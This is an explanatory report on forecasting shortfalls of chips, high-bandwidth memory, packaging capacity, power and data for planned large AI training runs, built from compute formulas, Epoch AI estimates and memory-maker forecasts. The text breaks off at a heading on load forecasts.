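# Forecasting shortages of chips, power and training data for planned AI training runs

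## What does a planned training run need, and what counts as a shortfall?

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, on a cluster of chips, and it usually lasts weeks to months. The chips, electricity and text it needs can take much longer to obtain, so developers of large AI models have to order them based on forecasts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, links a recent rise in its revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

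Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The totals are so large that they write 5e27 for a 5 followed by 27 zeros. They measure computing capacity, or compute, in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation has largely displaced the H100 in sales, but analysts still use the H100-equivalent as a unit.

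### Four uses of one pool of chips

Developers use their chips for four kinds of work. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word) in a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Experiments are trial runs done before a large training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained many small models, on budgets of 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP, to choose the size of a model that would take 3.8e25 FLOP to train. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests.

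Training, research, internal use and serving customers can all draw on the same machines. In its stock-market filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Serving customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and at most 44% of the bill a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took most of the rest. Anthropic also says customers want more than it can supply, so any chip it assigns to a training run could have been used to serve paying customers.

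A planner who counts only the final run, which produces the released model, will miss most of the demand for compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that a model writes or rewrites), basic research and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The estimates also have wide error bars and cover only three companies.

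The compute used in a final training run can fall while the total used to develop the model rises. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more in total once experiments are included. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but wider shift, in which improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Larger pretraining runs still help, but they face stronger competition for chips than they did a few years ago.

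### From a model to a number of chips

To turn a proposed model into an order for hardware, a planner needs two formulas. The first gives the size of the run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The model uses about two (one multiplication and one addition) to make its prediction, and the training software uses about four more to work out how to correct the model. This holds for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and *UberWeb* (2026) counts only these active parameters. Trinity Large, one of the models it lists, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3e24 FLOP. Counting all its parameters would give about thirty times as much.

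The second formula converts the size of the run into chips:

chips needed = training FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another.

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta documented it unusually well, so both formulas can be checked against it. Meta pretrained this dense model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79e25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8e25. The rule omits the attention step, in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the same model use an operation count that works out to about 9% higher per token.

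The chip estimate uses a training time of 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds, from Epoch AI's study of whether training can keep growing through 2030. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and the Llama Team measured utilisation of 38 to 43%. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives about 15,400 chips, while the team used up to 16,384. Downtime accounts for roughly that difference. In one 54-day stretch the job stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, though more than 90% of that time was still productive.

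Meta's model card implies lower utilisation. It reports 30.84 million chip-hours for the model, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. Over those hours, the run averaged about 35% of peak speed. The total may include some work outside pretraining, so the true average could be a little higher. But utilisation measured while a run is going well will overstate what the cluster delivers over months, and planners usually have only that measurement.

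Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even less certain, because much of the chips' time is spent generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining on the chips in their sample. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20% and their appendix 1 to 10%, which suggests that outsiders know little about the true figure. If a fifth of a run's FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, the run would need 60% more chip-time than the simple formula gives.

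The number of chips determines how much power a training run needs. Epoch AI starts with the H100's 700 watts, multiplies by 1.96 to include the rest of the server and the network, then by 1.2 to include cooling and power distribution, and rounds the result to 1,700 watts per chip. At that rate, 16,000 H100s need 27 megawatts (MW).

### An invented run of 5e27 FLOP

Suppose a hypothetical run uses 5e27 FLOP, about 130 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and lasts 120 days (10.4 million seconds). An H100-equivalent with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 4.1e21 FLOP in that time. The run therefore needs about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would draw about 2 gigawatts (GW) at 1.7 kilowatts each.

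The run also needs text. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the first formula, this gives a dense model with about 6.5 trillion parameters, trained on 130 trillion tokens. The Llama Team's experiments imply that more tokens would be better. They put the optimal number at 16.55 trillion for 3.8e25 FLOP, growing as compute to the power 0.53. Extrapolating this to 5e27 FLOP, far beyond anything the team tested, gives about 220 trillion tokens.

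| | Llama 3.1 405B | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 3.8e25 | 5e27 |
| Parameters | 405 billion | about 6.5 trillion (dense, 20 tokens each) |
| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | about 130 trillion (same rule) |
| Duration | 72 days | 120 days |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | 40% |
| Chips | about 16,000 H100s | about 1.2 million H100-equivalents |
| Power, with overheads | 27 MW | about 2 GW at the H100's efficiency |

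Several of these entries would change under different assumptions. At the 35% utilisation implied by Meta's chip-hours, the invented run would need 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It would need 600,000 if the developer could do all the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, without lowering utilisation. The power figure is somewhat high for a run that starts in 2026 or later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents and puts the power draw of its computing equipment at 2,090 watts per chip, against 1,453 watts for an H100. About 480,000 GB200s would provide the computing power the run needs using 1 GW, or perhaps 1.2 GW with cooling.

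Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, mostly rented or supplied by a parent company. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The invented run, at 1.2 million, would have needed Anthropic's whole fleet. OpenAI could have run it only by diverting chips from serving customers, since about half its compute in 2025 went to inference. But OpenAI's fleet had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, so a run planned for 2027 has to be compared with the fleet available that year.

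### What counts as a shortfall

A shortfall is the gap between what a developer's planned training run needs by a given date and what the developer will be able to get by then at a price it is willing to pay. The term means very little unless the date, the price and the developer are all specified.

Suppose the developer of the invented run has 900,000 H100-equivalents on the planned first day. It is 300,000 short that day, but may have no shortfall three months later. The second formula also lets a planner express the same gap in days or in FLOP. If the run starts on the planned day with the smaller fleet, it takes about 160 days to finish, or reaches about 3.7e27 FLOP if stopped after 120 days.

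The assumed price of chips also affects whether a developer faces a shortfall. The invented run uses about 3.5 billion chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a relative of the H100, so the run would cost about $5 billion to $10 billion. A developer with $6 billion to spend can afford enough chips at the lowest rent but little more than half of them at the highest, even though the market is the same.

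A developer may be short of chips that factories have not made yet, or of power from a station that nobody has built yet. Paying more then gets the developer a better place in the queue and possibly an earlier delivery, but it cannot produce the chips or power by next month. The limit is the lead time, which runs from the decision to obtain something to the day it is ready for use.

In other cases the resource exists but somebody else holds it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, over ten times what the invented run needs, but also finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Epoch AI's earlier study of growth to 2030 misjudged the share available to one training run, or at least defined it generously. It put that share at about 26% of the available chips, with a range of 16 to 40%,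 by assuming that the largest company would hold about a third of the stock and use 80% of its chips for training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's entire fleet came to at most about 13% of what Nvidia alone had sold. The study based the largest company's share on Google's stock of the two latest generations of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and did not separately deduct those that Google rents out or uses in its other businesses. A company could in principle take such chips back, but a plan that relies on this needs to include the cost of turning away their current users.

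A shortfall can also occur when the resources a developer can get are not good enough for the run. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower connections to memory and to other chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for it. If the hardware reached 30% utilisation instead of the planned 40%, the invented run would need 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the budget would show the lower quality as a need for more chips. Similarly, a count of all the text on the web would include material that the Llama Team threw out, such as duplicate pages, repeated lines like navigation menus, and documents that scored poorly on its quality filters.

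A developer's options depend on the kind of shortage. It can outbid another tenant for chips that are already running, and it can sometimes rewrite its software to suit a weaker chip. It mostly has to wait or change the plan if the chips haven't been made.

### Why planners want a range

Candid forecasters give wide ranges for supply. Epoch AI estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training in 2030, with an 80% range from 20 million to 400 million. The top of that range is twenty times the bottom, which a single figure of 100 million would have hidden. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that AI progress to 2030 could slow (for instance, because data or energy runs short), continue at its recent pace, or speed up.

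A range of delivery dates lets a planner compare the costs of different plans, which a single date does not. If a supplier promises the last chips for 1 March, a developer that hears only that date will contract for 2 GW of power from then. If it hears instead that the chance of delivery is 50% by 1 March and 90% by 1 August, it can compare the cost of five months of unused power with the price of a later contract or of renting some chips as a reserve.

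The run needs chips, power, a building and data all at once, and all four are less likely to be ready on time than any single one. A list of planned dates doesn't show this. If each has an 80% chance of being ready on the day and the four are independent, the chance that all are ready is 41%. In practice they are not independent, since a boom in demand can delay chips and transformers together. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 41%, but still well below 80%.

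An estimate's range can be too narrow, and a planner who sees only one estimate may have no sign of it. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosed power capacity to estimate that the company's fleet at the end of 2024 was 384,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 276,000 to 485,000. A second estimate, based on reported spending on cloud computing, was 506,000, about a third higher and outside that range. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the spending method needs more assumptions. It considers the two results reasonably consistent, given the spending estimate's wide error bars. For the end of 2025, the two methods agreed closely, at 1.74 and 1.64 million.

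## How do analysts estimate how many AI chips will be made?

Chip companies report revenue for whole divisions but not how many AI chips they make, so outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI does this by counting components. An AI chip has three main parts, each made by only a few companies, and the scarcest part limits how many finished chips can be made.

### The parts of an AI chip

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints dozens of large dies at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts them apart. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading AI chips of 2025 used 3 nm or 5 nm dies. Nvidia's B200 uses a 4 nm process, which belongs to the 5 nm family.

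High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, that sits beside the die and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it.

Advanced packaging joins the dies to the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with dense wiring. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that one company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging for current AI chips.

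Every chip needs all three, so an upper limit on output is:

chips = the smallest of (logic supply / logic per chip), (packaging supply / packaging per chip) and (HBM supply / HBM per chip)

If manufacturers have enough dies for nine million chips but only enough memory for three million, they can finish only three million.

### From chip sales to components

Epoch AI estimates how much the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used of the world's supply of each component in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Because these estimates cover the past, an analyst making a forecast has to replace past supply with planned capacity and calculate how many chips it would allow.

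Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each company sold, partly by dividing its AI revenue by estimated prices, with assumptions about which models it sold. It then adds chips that the company made but had not sold, because they used up the same parts. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of this to data-centre chips and divides that amount by the cost of making each chip. It also adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which Nvidia had built but could no longer sell after the United States restricted their export in April 2025.

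A finished chip reaches the customer weeks after the factories have used the parts. Epoch AI assumes a lag of 10 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. It therefore assigns about 77% of the logic in a quarter's sales, and two-thirds of the packaging and memory, to the previous quarter.

Three formulas then turn chips into components:

logic wafers = chips / (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

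packaging wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

Yield is the share of items that pass testing. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because TSMC cannot recover the dies or memory from a package that fails.

Epoch AI estimates supply differently for each component. For logic, it starts with the revenue TSMC reports for each process. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion, which at an assumed $20,000 each comes to about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, so it estimates 445,000 wafers worldwide.

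TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Industry reports put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI interpolates linearly between the two. To estimate total quarterly revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI divides a memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's estimated market share. It then checks its quarterly estimates against Micron's annual totals for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

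The last step divides the components each designer used by the supply.

### One chip through the calculation

Epoch AI has published most of the parameters needed to make this estimate for the B200. The chip has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. A 300-millimetre wafer with 3 millimetres lost around the edge has room for about 62 such dies, by a standard approximation. At a die yield of 60%, 37 of them work, enough for about 18 chips. At $17,000 per wafer, the logic in one B200 costs a little over $900, which agrees with the $900 in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

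Each B200 also carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, which costs $2,880 at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates packaging yield at 65 to 95%. At an 80% yield, a manufacturer has to buy $3,600 of memory for every B200 that works.

The number of packages per wafer needs a rougher estimate. Two dies and eight 11-by-11-millimetre memory stacks cover about 2,570 square millimetres. Perhaps 16 interposers of that size fit on a wafer, and about 13 of them would pass at 80% yield. Epoch AI estimates that this type of packaging costs $17,000 per wafer and $1,100 per B200, which implies a somewhat higher number, 15 or 16 good packages per wafer.

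The table shows what making a million B200s would require, assuming 16 packages per wafer and 80% yield. It also shows how many B200s could have been made if the world's entire supply in the fourth quarter of 2025 had gone to them.

| | Needed for 1 million B200s | World supply in the quarter | B200s this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (5 nm family) | 67,000 wafers | 640,000 wafers | 9.5 million |
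| Packaging | 78,000 wafers | about 200,000 wafers | 2.6 million |
| HBM | $3.6 billion | $11.2 billion | 3.1 million |

Packaging and memory limit production to similar numbers of chips here, while logic would allow far more. But Nvidia was already moving to the B300, which carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. With the same memory price, footprint and yield, memory would have been the limit, because the quarter's HBM would have been enough for only 2.1 million B300s.

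The hypothetical training run of 5e27 FLOP needed about 480,000 GB200s, which use the same processor. On these assumptions, making them would take about 5% of the quarter's 5 nm wafers, 19% of its packaging and 15% of its HBM. If Nvidia sold all of them in the first quarter of 2026, about $1.2 billion of the $1.7 billion of memory would fall in the last quarter of 2025 under Epoch AI's lags.

### What the four designers used in 2025

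Epoch AI estimated in its headline result that the four designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Its newer methodology gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The earlier model assumed that TSMC makes logic 16 weeks before sale, while the newer one assumes 10. The earlier model therefore compared chips sold in 2025 with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, rather than about 3.8 million. That difference is enough to explain most of the drop in the logic share from 12% to 10%.

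The tightest component changed from packaging to HBM during this period. The four designers used 98 to 99% of packaging capacity around the turn of 2025, but TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share was between 83 and 86% from the second quarter onwards. Their share of HBM rose from roughly two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Newer chips carried more memory, and American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, who stockpiled heavily just before the rules took effect. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

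The HBM percentage is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks. Epoch AI divides the packaging that AI chips use by total packaging capacity, so idle machines would lower that percentage. For HBM, it divides by the amount memory makers sold, so idle factories would not lower the percentage. AI chips use nearly all HBM, and their designers would buy most of it even in a glut. The main evidence that HBM was scarce is that suppliers had sold out for the year.

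Logic may not stay plentiful either, even though AI chips use only 10 to 12% of it. Makers of phones, PCs and network equipment use most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI chip designers can outbid those customers instead of waiting for new factories. Outbidding them gets harder as AI chip designers need more logic.

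The supply of suitable wafers is also about to shrink, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves from the 5 nm family to 3 nm. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers together. The four used roughly 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If all of those had been 3 nm, they would have taken more than a quarter of that year's world 3 nm output of 1.4 million, and twice as many would have taken more than half.

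### Wafers, packaging and chip sales in late 2026

Analysts can repeat Epoch AI's wafer calculation with newer figures. TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3 nm chips made up 33% of its wafer revenue, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). Wafers brought in about 85% of TSMC's total revenue at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, 3 nm revenue was about $13 billion, or 655,000 wafers at $20,000 each. That would be nearly double the 332,000 of a year earlier.

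The true increase is probably smaller. TSMC has probably raised its prices, since its gross margin rose from 59% to 66% over the year. At $22,000 a wafer, the top of Epoch AI's range, the count falls to about 595,000.

TSMC's managers say demand for AI chips remains well above what the company can supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). They also describe their planning for 2027 as "prudent", because expensive components and an uncertain economy are hurting consumer markets. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC intends to convert some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm. The conversion provides more wafers for Nvidia's Rubin chips but leaves fewer for chips that still use 5 nm. A further 3 nm factory in Tainan should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, according to a Taiwanese summary of TSMC's investor call, 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球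 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

Epoch AI relies on industry reports suggesting that TSMC will be able to package 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily to the middle of that range, TSMC can package about a million wafers over the year, nearly 60% more than in 2025. Its finance chief promises enough CoWoS packaging capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC has reason to reassure customers, because Intel is offering them a competing packaging technology.

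Wafers per month will become a poorer guide to the number of chips as packages get larger. According to the newsletter chippub (2026), TSMC plans to mass-produce packages in 2028 that are 14 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Its current large packages are 5.5 times that area. Only a handful of the new packages would fit on a wafer, although each would hold about ten large dies.

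Sales of finished chips, measured by computing power, provide a check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, in a finding dated 29 October 2026, estimates that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that they grew by a factor of roughly six in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

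An earlier Epoch AI figure, 3.3 times a year since 2022, is the growth rate of all existing computing capacity over a period that includes the surge of 2023. Anyone who projects it forward as growth in new supply will greatly overestimate how many chips will be made.

If packaging output grows by 60% in 2026, each packaging wafer must carry nearly 60% more computing power for sales to grow 2.5-fold. Better chip designs can provide that increase. Broadcom, which builds Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

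### When will the memory shortage end?

It will be difficult to make enough memory for all the chips TSMC could package. At 100,000 wafers a month, TSMC could make about 4.8 million B200-sized packages a quarter. With 288 gigabytes in each, as in the B300, they would need 1.4 billion gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's market estimate and a price of $15 per gigabyte imply that the world bought about 750 million gigabytes in the last quarter of 2025. HBM output would have to almost double in a year to use all of TSMC's packaging capacity.

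In its results for the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix (2026) said that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build. The company told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that the company put HBM demand at twice what it can deliver. SK Hynix expects DRAM volumes across the industry to grow by only about 25% in 2027, according to 조's *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"* (2026).

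SK Hynix profits when customers expect memory to be scarce until 2030, because they are then more likely to sign five-year contracts at today's prices. Its shares rose 11% on the day of the announcement. Its 80% operating margin in the quarter is good evidence that memory is scarce now, but it doesn't show that memory will be scarce in 2029.

SK Hynix's forecast of how long the HBM shortage will last has also moved by three years in twelve months, so it doesn't give planners a firm date. In October 2025 the company expected HBM supply to remain tight in 2027, according to a Korean newspaper report, 아시아경제's *'슈퍼사이클' SK하이닉스 "HBM, 2027년까지 공급 부족"* (2025). That forecast didn't rule out a longer shortage, and demand has since grown faster than the company expected.

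Other sellers also expect the shortage to continue. Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028, according to Chen's *Samsung* (2026). It is also moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. The chairman of ADATA, which sells memory modules, expects DRAM to be short for another ten years, according to TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026).

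Research firms expect the memory shortage to ease sooner than memory makers do. In TrendForce's base case, memory prices stabilise in mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). In its pessimistic case for the industry, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. The firm cites weak consumer electronics sales now and new factories due by 2028. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and says the market may shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). Some investors also fear a glut (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

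These firms sell research, so they gain little directly from high memory prices, though a forecast that contradicts the whole industry attracts attention. The head of Acer accuses memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, but Acer buys memory for its computers and would benefit if those makers lowered their prices.

The forecasts are easier to reconcile when HBM is considered separately from other DRAM. Weak phone and PC sales free up ordinary DRAM capacity, but this helps AI chips only once memory makers convert that capacity to HBM. *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports that Macquarie, an investment bank, expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, which could be the same year that average memory prices level off. Analysts consulted by Nikkei Asia expect HBM supply to meet only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027, according to Maruccia's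 *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*.

A developer planning a run for 2027 should therefore assume that HBM will be scarce, since even the optimists mostly expect relief only late that year. Nobody has strong evidence about whether the shortage will continue in 2028 and after. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) estimates that a leading training run in 2030 would cost $18 billion if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and $38 billion if the shortage lasts. The exact amounts depend on many assumptions about hardware and growth.

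### Double orders

Estimates of future demand can count the same need twice. A cloud company that needs 100 units of memory but expects its supplier to deliver only half of any order may order 200. Or it may order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel one order later. Either way, its orders total 200. When supply improves, the extra orders disappear, and the shortage turns out to have been smaller than it looked.

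SK Hynix rejects this reading of its order book and says the volumes under negotiation reflect customers' actual purchasing plans, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Its long-term contracts do cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But its claim to be sold out through 2029 includes demand still "under discussion," and customers can discuss the same purchases with its competitors. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly seeking agreements with both SK Hynix and Samsung. A supplier can't easily tell whether such customers need everything they are asking for.

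Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 mostly avoid this problem because they count chips that companies sold or built, not orders. Projections from these figures can still be misleading if customers were stockpiling. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the export controls, and those customers bought out of fear of the new rules as well as to meet current needs.

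### Are lithography machines next?

Some forecasts look further up the supply chain, to the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, the maximum, on the index Akimitsu uses to measure market concentration, compared with 8,100 for packaging and 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Makers of advanced logic chips and makers of the newest DRAM both need EUV machines, and they are expanding at the same time. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines.

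This evidence makes a machine shortage plausible but doesn't show that one is coming. A concentration index measures how few sellers there are, and a sole seller may still deliver on time. The customers' offer shows how badly they want SK Hynix to expand, and they would want that even if ASML had machines to spare. SK Hynix itself attributes a shortage through 2030 to difficult processes and slow construction.

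An analyst could test the claim as for the other components, by multiplying the planned wafers by the EUV exposures each one needs, dividing by the exposures a machine completes in a year, and comparing the result with ASML's expected deliveries. The answer matters most from about 2028, when many new factories will need equipment; TSMC alone is building 20.

### How much of the estimate is guesswork?

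Several important inputs are guesses, only loosely constrained by published evidence. Epoch AI has used 16, 12 and 10 weeks for the logic lag on different pages, and it estimates that AI chips make up anywhere from 15 to 70% of AMD's inventory. Packaging yield is especially important because every conversion uses it. According to chippub, a TSMC vice-president claimed in August 2026 that yields were above 98%. If that applied to the B200 example, the same memory would make 22% more chips than at an 80% yield. But the figure may be too high for that example, because TSMC has an interest in quoting a high yield and the process was more mature by 2026.

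To show the combined uncertainty, Epoch AI draws random values for the inputs 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of results. It trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when it assumes Nvidia built up its stock. In about 5% of draws for 2025, the four designers use more HBM than the world supplied, which is impossible, and in about 0% they use more packaging than was supplied.

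Comparisons with other analysts' figures suggest that most of Epoch AI's annual estimates are off by perhaps 5 to 15%, and some by more. Epoch AI estimates 4 to 13% more 3 nm wafers in each quarter of 2025 than the research firm SemiAnalysis does. Its estimate of AMD's packaging use that year, 55,000 wafers, is close to JP Morgan's 52,000. The gap is larger for Google in 2024, at 51,000 wafers from Epoch AI and 70,000 from JP Morgan, but JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom built for other companies. These checks are not fully independent, because SemiWiki and TrendForce supply some of Epoch AI's packaging capacity figures and are also among the sources used to confirm its results.

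Errors of this size make it impossible to tell from the estimate whether memory or packaging was scarcer for the B200. The HBM from the last quarter of 2025 would have been enough for 2.2 million B200s with the least favourable memory price and packaging yield in Epoch AI's ranges, and for 4 million with the most favourable. Packaging would have been enough for 2.1 to 3 million. Logic would have allowed more than either, 5.1 million even with the worst yields, but only if phone and PC makers had given up every 5 nm wafer they were using.

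## Will the power and the buildings be ready when the chips are?

A developer can't use AI chips without a building that has cooling and enough electricity, and these usually take longer to arrange than the chips. Bryant (2026) notes in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that Amazon typically buys servers only "a few months" before a data centre opens. Decisions about power and buildings come years earlier, so planners have to estimate how much electricity a run will need long before anyone orders the chips.

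### From FLOP to gigawatts

In 2024 Epoch AI worked out how much power the largest training run of 2030 would need. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 MW, and assumed that the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, at 2e29 FLOP. Power demand would grow much less than that:

power in 2030 = 27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3)

Three changes would together divide the power demand by 24. More efficient chips account for a factor of 4, since computing speed per watt had risen by 28% a year since 2010. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 2. Longer runs account for a factor of 3, since runs had been getting 20% longer each year, and at that rate the 72 days of Llama 3.1 would become about 216 days by 2030. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or 5.6 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6.

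The power a run needs depends heavily on how long developers are willing to train. A run that did the same work in 100 days instead of 216 would need about 12 GW. Developers have a reason to keep runs short, because better algorithms appear during a long run.

Epoch AI revised this assumption in a later forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry. The two organisations expect the length of runs to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, and they forecast that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The range covers the 10th to the 90th percentile. The yearly growth in power is:

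growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency by 40% and duration by 15%, the power needed grows 2.8-fold a year. If duration grew by 38% a year instead, about the middle of its historical range, power would grow only 2.3-fold. Over five years, the faster growth in duration would reduce the power needed by a factor of 2.5.

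The top of the range may be too high, because developers that refuse to train for longer could settle for smaller runs instead of building bigger clusters. The forecast also covers only demand. Epoch AI did not model power supply in detail, and it doubts that the upper end is feasible by 2030.

Six gigawatts is only about 0.5% of the generating capacity installed in the United States, but it is difficult to deliver that much power to one place. Even the most energy-intensive factories, such as aluminium smelters, draw about 1 GW. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest single campuses to reach 2 to 5 GW by 2030. A training run that needed more power than that would have to use several campuses at once, as Google DeepMind has already done for some of its models.

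### Load forecasts and equipment orders

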